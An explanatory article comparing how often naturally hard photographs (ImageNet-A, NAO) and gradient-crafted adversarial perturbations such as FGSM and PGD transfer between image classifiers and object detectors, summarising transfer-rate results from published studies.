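# Do natural hard photographs fool other image classifiers more reliably than adversarial perturbations do?

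## What are the two kinds of fooling image, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dragonfly" or "garbage truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, and two rather different kinds of picture make them err. Some unmodified photographs, clear enough to a person, happen to be hard for a given network. And someone who has access to the network's internals can take an ordinary picture that it labels correctly and shift the pixels, by amounts too small to notice, until it labels the picture wrongly. Either kind of fooling image sometimes also fools a second network that played no part in finding it. Researchers then say that the image transfers. (This has nothing to do with transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a network trained for one task to another.)

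### Classifiers and the photographs they learn from

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers written together as θ. For a training image x with correct label y, a loss function L(θ, x, y) is small when the network gives y a high probability and large when it does not. The training algorithm computes the gradient, which is the set of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter, and repeatedly moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers then test the network on images kept out of training, and its accuracy is the share it labels correctly. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) uses the two standard measures of error. Top-1 error is the share of images on which the network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share on which the correct label is not among its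 five best guesses.

Most of the relevant work uses ImageNet, a collection that held 14,197,122 labelled photographs by August 2014. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's makers sorted them under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. But a network "trained on ImageNet" has usually learned from a much smaller selection made for a yearly contest. From 2012 that selection had 1,000 classes, none a subclass of another, with 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Some classes differ only slightly, since 120 of them are breeds of dog. The organisers withheld the test labels, so authors often report accuracy on the validation photographs instead.

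To collect the photographs, the organisers entered the names of each class into image search engines, first in English and then in languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each result showed the object. They used the same procedure for the training, validation and test photographs, so accuracy on the ordinary test images measures performance on pictures very like the training ones. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the contest's winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, against roughly 5% for a trained person. A network can score that well and still fail badly on both kinds of fooling image.

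CIFAR-10 is a small alternative that takes little compute. It has 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture is only 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* explains that a file stores each picture as 3,072 bytes, one each for the red, green and blue values of its 1,024 pixels. A byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why 255 appears in so many papers on perturbations.

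### Perturbations computed from a model's gradients

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for pictures with small, deliberately harmful changes, and they stated the search for one as an optimisation problem. Write the image x as a list of n pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let f be the classifier and l some wrong label. The task is to find the smallest change r that produces that label:

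$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label l, and searched for the smallest weight on size that still produced the wrong label.

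Most later work turns the problem round. It fixes how large the change may be and looks for the most damaging change of that size:

$$\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The perturbation is δ, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The cap on that change, ε, is the perturbation budget. The loss is the same one used in training, but here the parameters θ are fixed and the pixels change. Choosing how to change them requires only the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, which is positive where raising the value would raise the loss and negative where lowering it would.

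Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest way to use it, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full amount the cap allows, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the best possible attack under the cap.

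Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can fool a classifier by considering a linear one, whose score for a label is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Moving each of the n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε times n times the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 8/255, the score changes by about 96 times that average size, although no value moves by more than about 3% of its range. The total effect grows with the size of the picture, while the cap on each pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

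The one-step method is weaker where the loss curves within the budget, because the gradient at the original picture may point the wrong way a short distance off. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

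In this formula, xᵗ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, and 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations, here all those within the budget. If a step takes the picture outside the allowed set around the original x, the projection Π returns it to the nearest allowed picture. When the budget caps the change to each pixel value, Π does this by clipping each value to its allowed range.

Take a pixel with a red value of 120 and a budget of 8, so that the value may lie anywhere from 112 to 128. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 when they trained networks on CIFAR-10. If the gradient were positive every time, the value would go to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and clipping would hold it at 128 for the other three steps. If the sign changed halfway, the value would start back down, which a single step cannot do. (Mądry and colleagues in fact start from a random point within the budget,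 not from the original picture, but the arithmetic is the same.)

A budget of 8/255 lets every red, green and blue value in the picture move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, and all of them may move at once. It is written as a fraction because pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The budget is a rough proxy for whether a person would still see the same thing, and interpreting it requires knowing the dataset and the norm, which is the way the perturbation's size is measured. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues allow 0.3, or about 76 steps. That would ruin many colour photographs, but a digit stays readable because its pixels are nearly all either ink or paper. Some papers instead cap the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is on a different scale. Moving every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 8/255 gives a Euclidean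 length of about 1.74.

The formulas for the one-step method and PGD push the model away from the correct label but don't specify which wrong label it predicts. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, say "ostrich", instead computes the loss for "ostrich" and changes the image in steps that reduce it.

The same machinery gives the best-known defence. Adversarial training perturbs the training images against the current state of the network, typically with PGD, and then updates the parameters to lower the loss on those perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum, in which the attacker picks the worst δ within the budget for each image and training picks the θ that does best against those choices:

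$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

### Photographs found by searching

A hard photograph is an existing picture, from Flickr for instance, that someone finds rather than optimises, so it involves no δ, budget or gradient. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used adversarial filtration to build the test set ImageNet-A. In this method, researchers download many photographs that carry a user's label or tag, run a chosen model on them and delete the ones it labels correctly. People then look through the rest and keep the clear pictures that really show the labelled object, which leaves photographs that a person can label but the chosen model cannot.

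Whether these photographs should be called "adversarial" is partly a matter of taste. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input "intentionally designed" to cause a mistake, which would exclude an ordinary holiday photograph of an alligator. Hendrycks and colleagues extend the term to photographs that were taken with no intent to fool a classifier but were selected in a search for failures.

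A filter finds only failures already in the pool, so its yield depends on how many photographs one downloads and how often the model errs on them, whereas PGD can start from almost any picture the model gets right. The filter needs only the model's predictions, while PGD needs its gradients. A perturbed picture keeps the original's label, on the assumption that such a small change cannot turn a frog into a truck. Somebody has to check the label of a photograph, and can get it wrong, for instance when the picture contains two objects that are both on the list.

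A perturbed picture also has an original that differs from it only by δ, so if the model labels the original correctly, δ caused the error. A hard photograph has no such original, so filtration shows that the model failed but not whether the cause was a half-hidden object, an odd angle, or a background that usually goes with something else.

### Source, target and transfer rate

The source model is the one on which someone found or made a fooling image, and the target model is a different one on which they then test it. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define transfer as the target model mislabeling an image that the source model mislabels. If P images fool the source model and Q of those also fool the target model, the transfer rate is Q/P.

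If 100 images fool model A and 60 of them also fool model B, the transfer rate from A to B is 60%. The rate from B to A must be measured separately, using images found or made to fool B.

This is untargeted transfer, where any wrong label from B counts. Targeted transfer is stricter, because B must give the wrong label the attacker chose. Suppose the attacker wanted "ostrich" for all 100 pictures and got it from A each time. If B labels 10 of them "ostrich" and gives 50 others some other wrong label, the untargeted rate is still 60%, but the targeted rate is 10%. Hard photographs have only an untargeted rate, because nobody chose their wrong label in advance.

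The denominator of a reported transfer rate can vary. Gu and colleagues call Q/P the "fooling rate", but their survey's glossary defines that term as the percentage of images that the target model misclassifies, whether or not they fool the source. If the attacker had started with 125 pictures, and the 25 that failed to fool A also failed to fool B, the glossary's definition would give 48% for the same attack, rather than 60%. Many papers report neither figure and instead give the target model's accuracy on the fooling images. If every image in the set fools the source, the transfer rate is 100% minus that accuracy.

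Security researchers took up transfer because, at a high enough rate, it would let an attacker with no access to a company's model (a "black-box" setting) build a substitute, compute perturbations on it, and send the results to the real model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) tested this attack on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. It also distinguished transfer between models that use the same technique from transfer between techniques, such as from a neural network to a decision tree. Szegedy and colleagues had already distinguished target networks with a different design or starting point from those trained on a separate set of images.

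Those distinctions also matter for explaining why unrelated models fail on the same image. The cause could lie in the models, in the data they share, or in the image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that near-linearity makes networks fragile, and if so, most networks share that weakness. Two networks of different designs that learned from the same 1.28 million photographs may both associate green pasture with "cow", or may both rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Or the image may be hard for any recogniser because the object is small or badly lit.

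In principle, one can separate these by changing one thing at a time. The model's design is easy to change, but the data is harder. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves of 30,000 with no image in common, but both halves came from the same collection, so any regularity that runs through the whole collection is in each of them.

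## How often do photographs that fool one model fool others?

The main measurements come from ImageNet-A, a test set that Hendrycks and colleagues made by adversarial filtration, with ResNet-50, then a standard 50-layer network, as the source model. Between 2019 and 2021 they tested the photographs on more than two dozen other networks and found transfer rates from about 72% to almost 100%. For the strongest models of 2025, the rate is around 10%, and lower in some tests.

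### Building ImageNet-A

The 1,000 classes of the ImageNet contest include many that people mix up, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore first chose 200 classes among which any confusion would be egregious, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They avoided rare classes ("snow leopard"), things that had changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), abstract classes ("spiral"), classes that usually appear in the background ("valley"), and groups that overlap ("honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house").

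The photographs came from iNaturalist, where users have labelled millions of animal pictures; Flickr, where users tag their own pictures; and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Users' labels have an advantage over search rankings because a search engine may itself rank images with a convolutional network (the type of network, ResNets included, that slides small pattern detectors across a picture). Photographs that such networks get wrong would then tend to rank lower, which may slightly affect the DuckDuckGo part of the pool.

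Hendrycks and colleagues kept only photographs that two ResNet-50s both clearly misclassified. Both networks had trained on all 1,000 classes. They trained one further on the chosen 200, and for the other they ignored the scores for the remaining 800. Each network labelled ten different crops of every photograph. They discarded a photograph if any of the twenty predictions was right, or if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%.

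At this point a few confusions, such as between Persian cats and lynxes, dominated the pool. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a wide spread of errors, so they made a shortlist in which no confusion appeared more than 15 times. From it they picked by hand good-quality pictures that showed the labelled object and nothing from the other 199 classes. This left 7,500 photographs, an average of 37.5 per class.

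The dragonfly class shows how severe this selection is. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 dragonfly pictures from iNaturalist, and a basic filter left 8,925 of them, or 11%. From a shortlist of 1,452, they picked 80 by hand for the test set, about one in a thousand of the pictures downloaded, though they note that hundreds more would have served. The shortlist allowed at most 15 pictures per wrong label, so the filter networks must have given these dragonflies at least 97 of the 199 possible wrong labels.

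The 7,500 photographs therefore over-represent ResNet-50 errors that are flagrant, varied and obvious to a person, and this selection affects the transfer rates.

### Transfer rates by architecture

Every photograph in ImageNet-A fools the source model, so each transfer rate below is 100% minus the tested model's accuracy on the set. For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues report that a ResNeXt-50, a close relative of the ResNet-50, correctly labels 89.22% of ordinary test images from ImageNet-A's 200 classes. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

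| Network | Description | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | very small convolutional network | 1.12 | 98.88 |
| ResNet-18 | shallow version of the source design | 1.15 | 98.85 |
| AlexNet | winner of the 2012 contest | 1.77 | 98.23 |
| VGG-19 | plain stack of 19 layers | 2.11 | 97.89 |
| DenseNet-121 | layers linked to many earlier layers | 2.16 | 97.84 |
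| ResNet-50 | source design, trained afresh | 2.17 | 97.83 |
| ResNet-152 | deep version of the source design | 6.05 | 93.95 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | wide relative of the ResNet | 10.2 | 89.8 |
| DeiT-small | small vision transformer | 19.1 | 80.9 |
| Res2Net-152 | ResNet with a different building block | 22.4 | 77.6 |
| DeiT-base | larger vision transformer | 28.2 | 71.8 |

The newly trained ResNet-50 misclassifies 97.8% of the photographs. It has the same design as the filter networks and learned from the same kind of data, but it was trained separately from its own random starting point, so these errors can't be accidents of one training run. Changing the design also makes little difference, as long as the new network is about as accurate. VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 have quite different designs, but their error rates are within 0.1 percentage points of the retrained ResNet-50's.

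Photographs that fool a ResNet-50 almost always fool weaker networks too. AlexNet, which is older and shallower, classifies only about 133 of the 7,500 correctly. Weak networks fail on many photographs, but this result was not guaranteed, since some photographs could have fooled the ResNet-50 for reasons peculiar to deep networks and been easy for AlexNet.

Stronger networks do better, and within the ResNet family accuracy rises steadily with depth, from 1.15% with 18 layers to 1.87% with 34, 2.17% with 50, 4.72% with 101 and 6.05% with 152. Changing the architecture can raise accuracy more than adding layers. A ResNet-50 with Squeeze-and-Excitation, a small add-on that lets the network reweight its internal signals using a summary of the whole picture, reaches 6.17%, slightly above the plain ResNet-152. Res2Net, which replaces the ResNet's building block with one that combines patterns at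 several sizes, reaches 14.59% with 50 layers and 22.4% with 152, nearly four times the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-152.

Of the models in the table, the vision transformers differ most from the one used to select the photographs. A transformer divides the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, without convolutions. DeiT-base, one of these transformers, still fails on almost 72% of the photographs. That rate should be far lower if the photographs exploited some quirk of convolution. DeiT-small is 4.5 points more accurate than the 50-layer Res2Net, which has about as many parameters (19.1% against 14.59%), but that lead may have nothing to do with the architecture. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, DeiT's training includes Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and Mixup alone raised the accuracy of a ResNet by about 4 points.

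So by 2021 transfer was already falling as networks improved, though it remained high for every network in the table. But these networks were all trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, and a model trained mainly on other pictures is a harder test of transfer.

### Scores of models from 2025

Many recent image models descend from CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* introduced. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and training teaches the pair to predict which caption belongs with which picture. To use CLIP as a classifier, one runs all the class names through the text network and compares each name's embedding v_k with the picture's embedding u:

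$$p(k \mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(u,v_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(u,v_j)/\tau)}$$

Here cos(u, v_k) is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The cosine is largest when they point the same way. The temperature τ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the closest name, and the name with the highest probability is the predicted label. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on labelled examples from these classes.

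*Perception Encoder* (2025) presents a family of such models, called PEcore, trained on 5.4 billion public pictures and their accompanying text. It reports scores for PEcore and for rivals, including SigLIP 2, another CLIP-type family. *DINOv3* (2025) uses a different method, the linear probe, which freezes a trained image network and trains only one linear layer on top of it, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. The comparison can therefore include networks that were trained on pictures alone and have no text side, such as DINOv3 itself.

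| Image model | Method | Ordinary ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B | zero-shot | 76.2 | 45.1 | 54.9 |
| SigLIP2-B | zero-shot | 78.2 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| PEcore B | zero-shot | 78.4 | 62.4 | 37.6 |
| PEcore L | zero-shot | 83.5 | 89.0 | 11.0 |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | zero-shot | 85.0 | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| PEcore G | zero-shot | 85.4 | 92.6 | 7.4 |
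| Franca | linear probe | 84.8 | 56.5 | 43.5 |
| DINOv2 | linear probe | 87.3 | 81.7 | 18.3 |
| DINOv3 | linear probe | 88.4 | 86.9 | 13.1 |
| PEcore G | linear probe | 89.3 | 89.0 | 11.0 |

The largest PEcore model misclassifies about 555 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, roughly a tenth as many as DeiT-base. Some of those 555 are probably mislabeled. The model scores higher on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet because ordinary ImageNet includes many similar dog breeds, while the 200 classes of ImageNet-A are easy to tell apart. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still includes ImageNet-A as a "challenging natural adversarial test set", and that description holds for smaller models.

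Model size matters. SigLIP-B has about as many parameters in its image network as DeiT-base and learned from billions of captioned pictures, yet more than half of the photographs still fool it. Within the PEcore family, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises from 62.4% to 89.0% to 92.6% as the image network grows from 0.09 to 0.32 to 1.88 billion parameters. Some of that gain may come from sharper input, because the three models take pictures 224, 336 and 448 pixels wide. PEcore's training collection of 5.4 billion public pictures may also have included some of the ImageNet-A photographs with their tags, which would inflate the scores.

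The hard photographs tend to fool better models less often, but accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to how often they will fool a particular model. Franca, which like DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, is only 3.6 points behind DINOv3 on ordinary ImageNet but 30.4 points behind on ImageNet-A. AIMv2, which learned to predict both pixels and text, scores 87.9% on ordinary ImageNet and 74.5% on ImageNet-A, whereas PEcore G scores 89.3% and 89.0% under the same method.

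*Perception Encoder* and *DINOv3* both report scores for three large models. On ordinary ImageNet, the models are about 4 points more accurate with a linear layer trained on ImageNet than with class names alone. On ImageNet-A, they are less accurate with the linear layer: 89.0% against 92.6% for PEcore G, 84.6% against 90.5% for the largest SigLIP 2, and 81.6% against 87.3% for EVA-CLIP, which has about 18 billion parameters. This would be expected if training on ImageNet's own photographs taught some of the habits that lead to errors on the hard photographs. The comparison is loose, because the two papers used different image sizes. If one also had its models choose among all 1,000 labels and the other among 200, that difference could produce the same gap.

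Multimodal language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, are harder to compare because evaluations of them as classifiers have mostly used other test sets. *Revisiting MLLMs* (2024) found that Qwen2-VL, an open model, averaged 92.7% on conventional classification sets, matching a SigLIP baseline. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76.4% on ordinary ImageNet, and 82.4% after the labels were corrected. None of these scores is for hard photographs. Small differences between scores may also not mean much, since correcting the labels raised GPT-4o's score by 6 points, which is nearly as large as PEcore G's whole failure rate on ImageNet-A.

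*How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2023) tested multimodal models on images that CLIP had misclassified, which gives the closest thing to a transfer rate for such models. On DomainNet, a collection that mixes photographs with sketches, paintings and clip art, GPT-4V labelled 52.3% of CLIP's failures correctly and the open model LLaVA 12.8%, so the transfer rates were 47.7% and 87.2%. LLaVA uses an image encoder from CLIP, so it is hardly an independent target and its high rate is unsurprising. The GPT-4V figure is more informative, but it comes from a 2023 model and includes images that aren't photographs.

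### Photographs that fool object detectors

ImageNet-A is one collection with one source design. Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) provide a second example in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, which applies the same idea to object detectors, models that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. Their source model was EfficientDet-D7, trained on MSCOCO (118,287 training pictures, 80 categories of everyday object). They ran it on the training set of OpenImages (about 1.9 million pictures, 600 categories) and looked for two kinds of confident error.

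They matched a predicted box to a true one if the area the two shared was more than half the total area they covered. When the detector's confidence was above 0.8, they counted a matched box with the wrong label as an egregious misclassification and an unmatched box as a hard false positive. They ignored missed objects, which are common in crowded scenes.

This search found 43,860 pictures. Five annotators then decided by majority vote whether each picture's label was correct and its object easy to recognise. The object could not be blurred, obstructed, poorly boxed, or merely depicted in a drawing or on a billboard. Only 18.1% of the pictures passed. A second set of annotation rounds added boxes for every object in MSCOCO's 80 categories, and the finished set, NAO, has 7,934 pictures and 9,943 objects.

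Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP) rather than simple accuracy. A detector's mAP is higher when it finds more of the objects in each category and adds fewer false boxes. The score is averaged over categories and runs from 0 to 100. Lau and colleagues measured it for seven detectors.

| Detector | MSCOCO mAP | NAO mAP | Relative drop (%) | NAO mAP, ignoring objects outside the 80 categories |
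|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 36.3 | 22.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 69.7 | 17.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 59.9 | 24.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 71.7 | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 70.6 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 69.6 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 (source) | 53.4 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 26.6 |

(The MSCOCO figure for YOLOv3 comes from a different portion of the test data, because Lau and colleagues list none for the usual one.)

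EfficientDet-D7 suffers the largest relative drop, as expected, since the photographs were selected to fool it. But YOLOv3, RetinaNet and EfficientDet-D2 score even lower on NAO, although the photographs weren't selected to fool them. Scores range from 21 to 53 on MSCOCO but only from 10 to 15.2 on NAO, so the better detectors lose almost all of their advantage.

These numbers are not transfer rates, because a picture with one bad error may contain other objects that every detector finds. That is why even the source model scores above zero. Many of the errors also involve objects that a detector trained on MSCOCO has no label for, such as a shark marked as an airplane or a moth marked as an umbrella. The last column excludes these cases, and the drops are smaller. EfficientDet-D7 loses half of its MSCOCO score instead of three quarters, and Faster R-CNN scores slightly higher than on MSCOCO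 (22.8 against 21.2). Lau and colleagues conclude that results stay considerably worse than on MSCOCO even with this exclusion, which is true for six of the seven detectors.

Lau and colleagues trace part of the shared failure to gaps in MSCOCO, which has no "fish" category, for instance, and so contains few underwater pictures. They used a separate ResNet-50 to map pictures from all three collections by similarity, and the NAO pictures clustered where MSCOCO was sparse. One such cluster contained fish that the detector misclassified as birds, and another contained insects that it misclassified as umbrellas. The map reduces 2,048 dimensions to two, so it is suggestive at best.

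Lau and colleagues also tested what the detectors use inside and outside the box. They cut objects out with Mask R-CNN and pasted them onto six new backgrounds, such as a beach and a road, and the detectors' probabilities barely changed. When they swapped random patches within EfficientDet-D7's boxes until the shape was hard to recognise, its confidence fell only modestly, and it still labelled one scrambled shark an "airplane". Results were similar for ordinary MSCOCO objects, so the detector seems to rely on local texture and parts both when it is right and when it is wrong.

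## How often do gradient-crafted perturbations fool other models?

How often gradient-crafted perturbations fool other models varies widely with the size of the perturbation. In the first large test on ImageNet, researchers crafted perturbations on each of five networks and tested them on the other four. Perturbations that changed a typical pixel value by one or two on a 0-to-255 scale fooled the other networks about 8% of the time. When the same attack changed it by about 23, the rate was about 80%. The rate also depends on which network supplies the gradients, how many steps the attack takes, and whether any wrong label counts or only the one the attacker chose.

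### The first tests, on handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported transfer, measured it on MNIST with small networks that had no convolutional layers. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbations that fooled it on every image, then tested the perturbed digits on the other networks. Digits perturbed to fool a network with two inner layers of 100 units also fooled a similar network with 200 units per layer 6.6% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 20.3%. The digits that fooled these two networks most often (47% and 48%) had been perturbed to fool a linear classifier trained with a heavy penalty on large parameters. Fooling that classifier took changes more than twice as large as fooling either network, which probably helped the digits transfer.

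In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether transfer requires shared training images. They trained network A and network B, which had larger layers, on one half of the MNIST training digits, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other half. They perturbed the test digits by a root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change per pixel) of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 15/255, and then scaled the same perturbations up to 0.1, or about 26/255. Any wrong label counted as fooling the network.

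| Source → target | Design | Training half | Transfer rate at 0.06 (%) | Transfer rate at 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | different | same | 26.2 | 98 |
| B → A | different | same | 6.25 | 96 |
| A → C | same | different | 5.9 | 43 |
| C → A | same | different | 8.2 | 27 |
| B → C | different | different | 5.1 | 22 |
| C → B | different | different | 8.2 | 50 |
| Random noise | – | – | 2.2–2.6 | 2.6–2.8 |

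All three networks misclassify about 2% of unperturbed test digits, and random noise of either size barely changes that rate. Enlarging the perturbations by about two thirds made transfer nearly complete between networks that shared training images, but only 22% to 50% between those that didn't. At the larger size, changing the design reduced transfer far less than changing the training images did. This single experiment used only three small networks, but it is early evidence that the training images matter more than the design.

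Goodfellow and colleagues then measured transfer for their one-step method, again on MNIST, with a budget of 0.25 (about 64/255). The method fooled an ordinary network on 89.4% of the digits. Digits perturbed on that network fooled an adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while digits perturbed on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Both transfer rates are shares of all the perturbed digits, including those that did not fool the network they were made on. This matters because the adversarially trained network misclassified only 17.9% of the digits perturbed against it.

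*Transferability in Machine Learning* tested other techniques besides neural networks, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by finding the most similar training images. It measured transfer between every pair of techniques and hypothesised that transfer is consistently strong both within and between them. But the images were small (digits and traffic signs), and in the attacks on commercial services, the attacker controlled the target's training data.

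### Untargeted and targeted transfer on ImageNet

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) raised both of those limits in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, which moved the question to ImageNet. They chose 100 validation photographs that five networks all labelled correctly. The networks were three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, a 2014 design that detects patterns of several sizes at once. Their 100-step attack produced root-mean-square changes of about 23/255. A one-step attack would need a budget of about 23/255 to match that, nearly three times the common 8/255. Every perturbed photograph fooled the network it was crafted on, so the percentages below are transfer rates in the strict sense, and they count any wrong label.

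| Source | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 87 | 82 | 81 | 89 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 | – | 79 | 79 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 80 | – | 79 | 82 |
| VGG-16 | 78 | 83 | 83 | – | 95 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 | 62 | 66 | 81 | – |
| Random noise of similar size | 17 | 14 | 22 | 26 | 33 |

In the last row, noise of the same size, made without any gradient, causes GoogLeNet to fail on a third of the photographs, so some of the 95% in its column is not due to VGG-16. Most of the transfer rates are still well above the noise rates. With only 100 photographs, a rate near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between GoogLeNet's weak transfer to the ResNets and the other transfer rates is too large to be chance.

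When Liu and colleagues ran the attack with much smaller steps, it produced changes of 1.2 to 1.6 intensity levels out of 255. These still fooled the source network every time, but they fooled the other networks on only 0% to 16% of the photographs.

Targeted transfer was far rarer. For each photograph, Liu and colleagues chose a wrong label far in meaning from the right one. Perturbations of about 23/255 made the source network give the chosen label every time, but the other networks gave it only 0% to 4% of the time. Increasing the size to about 31/255 raised the highest rate only to 5%.

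Liu and colleagues then computed perturbations against the averaged predictions of four networks and tested them on the fifth. Untargeted rates rose to between 94% and 100%, with smaller perturbations of about 17/255. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes this as a 100% chance of fooling the target, but the rate was 100% for only one of the five targets. Targeted rates rose to 46% on ResNet-50, 43% on ResNet-101, 38% on ResNet-152, 24% on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet, with perturbations of about 30/255. The ResNets had the highest targeted rates, probably because two other ResNets were among the four sources each time.

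Targeted transfer from a single source model has also improved. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trained a separate network to produce the perturbations. With VGG-19 as the source, ResNet-50 gave the chosen label to 47.07% of the perturbed ImageNet validation photographs. That was nearly three times the rate of the best earlier method that trained a network this way, and nearly nine times that of a leading method that works on each photograph separately.

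Liu and colleagues also sent their perturbed photographs to Clarifai, a company that sold image labelling. They knew nothing about its model or training data, and its list of labels differed from ImageNet's. Of the 100 photographs from the targeted attack on VGG-16, 57% got labels unrelated to the true one, and 2% got labels close to the attack's target. For the attack on four networks at once, the figures were 76% and 18%. They judged by eye which labels counted as unrelated or close, so these rates are rougher than the others.

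### Transfer within and between model families

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made a broader comparison. They tested all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet models, which came from seven families and were published between 2012 and 2017. They drew 1,000 validation photographs and left out those that the source model already got wrong. They calculated their rates over all the perturbed photographs, including the few that failed to fool the source model.

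When any wrong label counted as a success, perturbations from an iterated attack transferred close to 100% of the time between DenseNets of different depths, and the same was true of ResNets and VGGs. They often transferred much less reliably to other architectures. Su and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore work out a hidden model's design by checking which family's perturbations fool it.

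Perturbations made on VGG-16 or VGG-19 were the exception, transferring well to all the other models under every attack that Su and colleagues tried. They suggest this is because the later designs grew out of the VGGs' plain stack of convolutions. VGG-16's perturbations fooled Inception-v2 (a successor of GoogLeNet) very often, but Inception-v2's were much less effective against VGG-16.

The near-100% rates come from a perturbation budget of 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in Su and colleagues' formulas, that is about 76/255, which is very large for a colour photograph. Rates were lower at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, though transfer was still easier within a family. Su and colleagues list no rates for random noise, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the size of the perturbation alone. The networks also take pictures of different sizes, so some photographs needed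 cropping or a white border before the target could process them, which may account for part of the gap between families.

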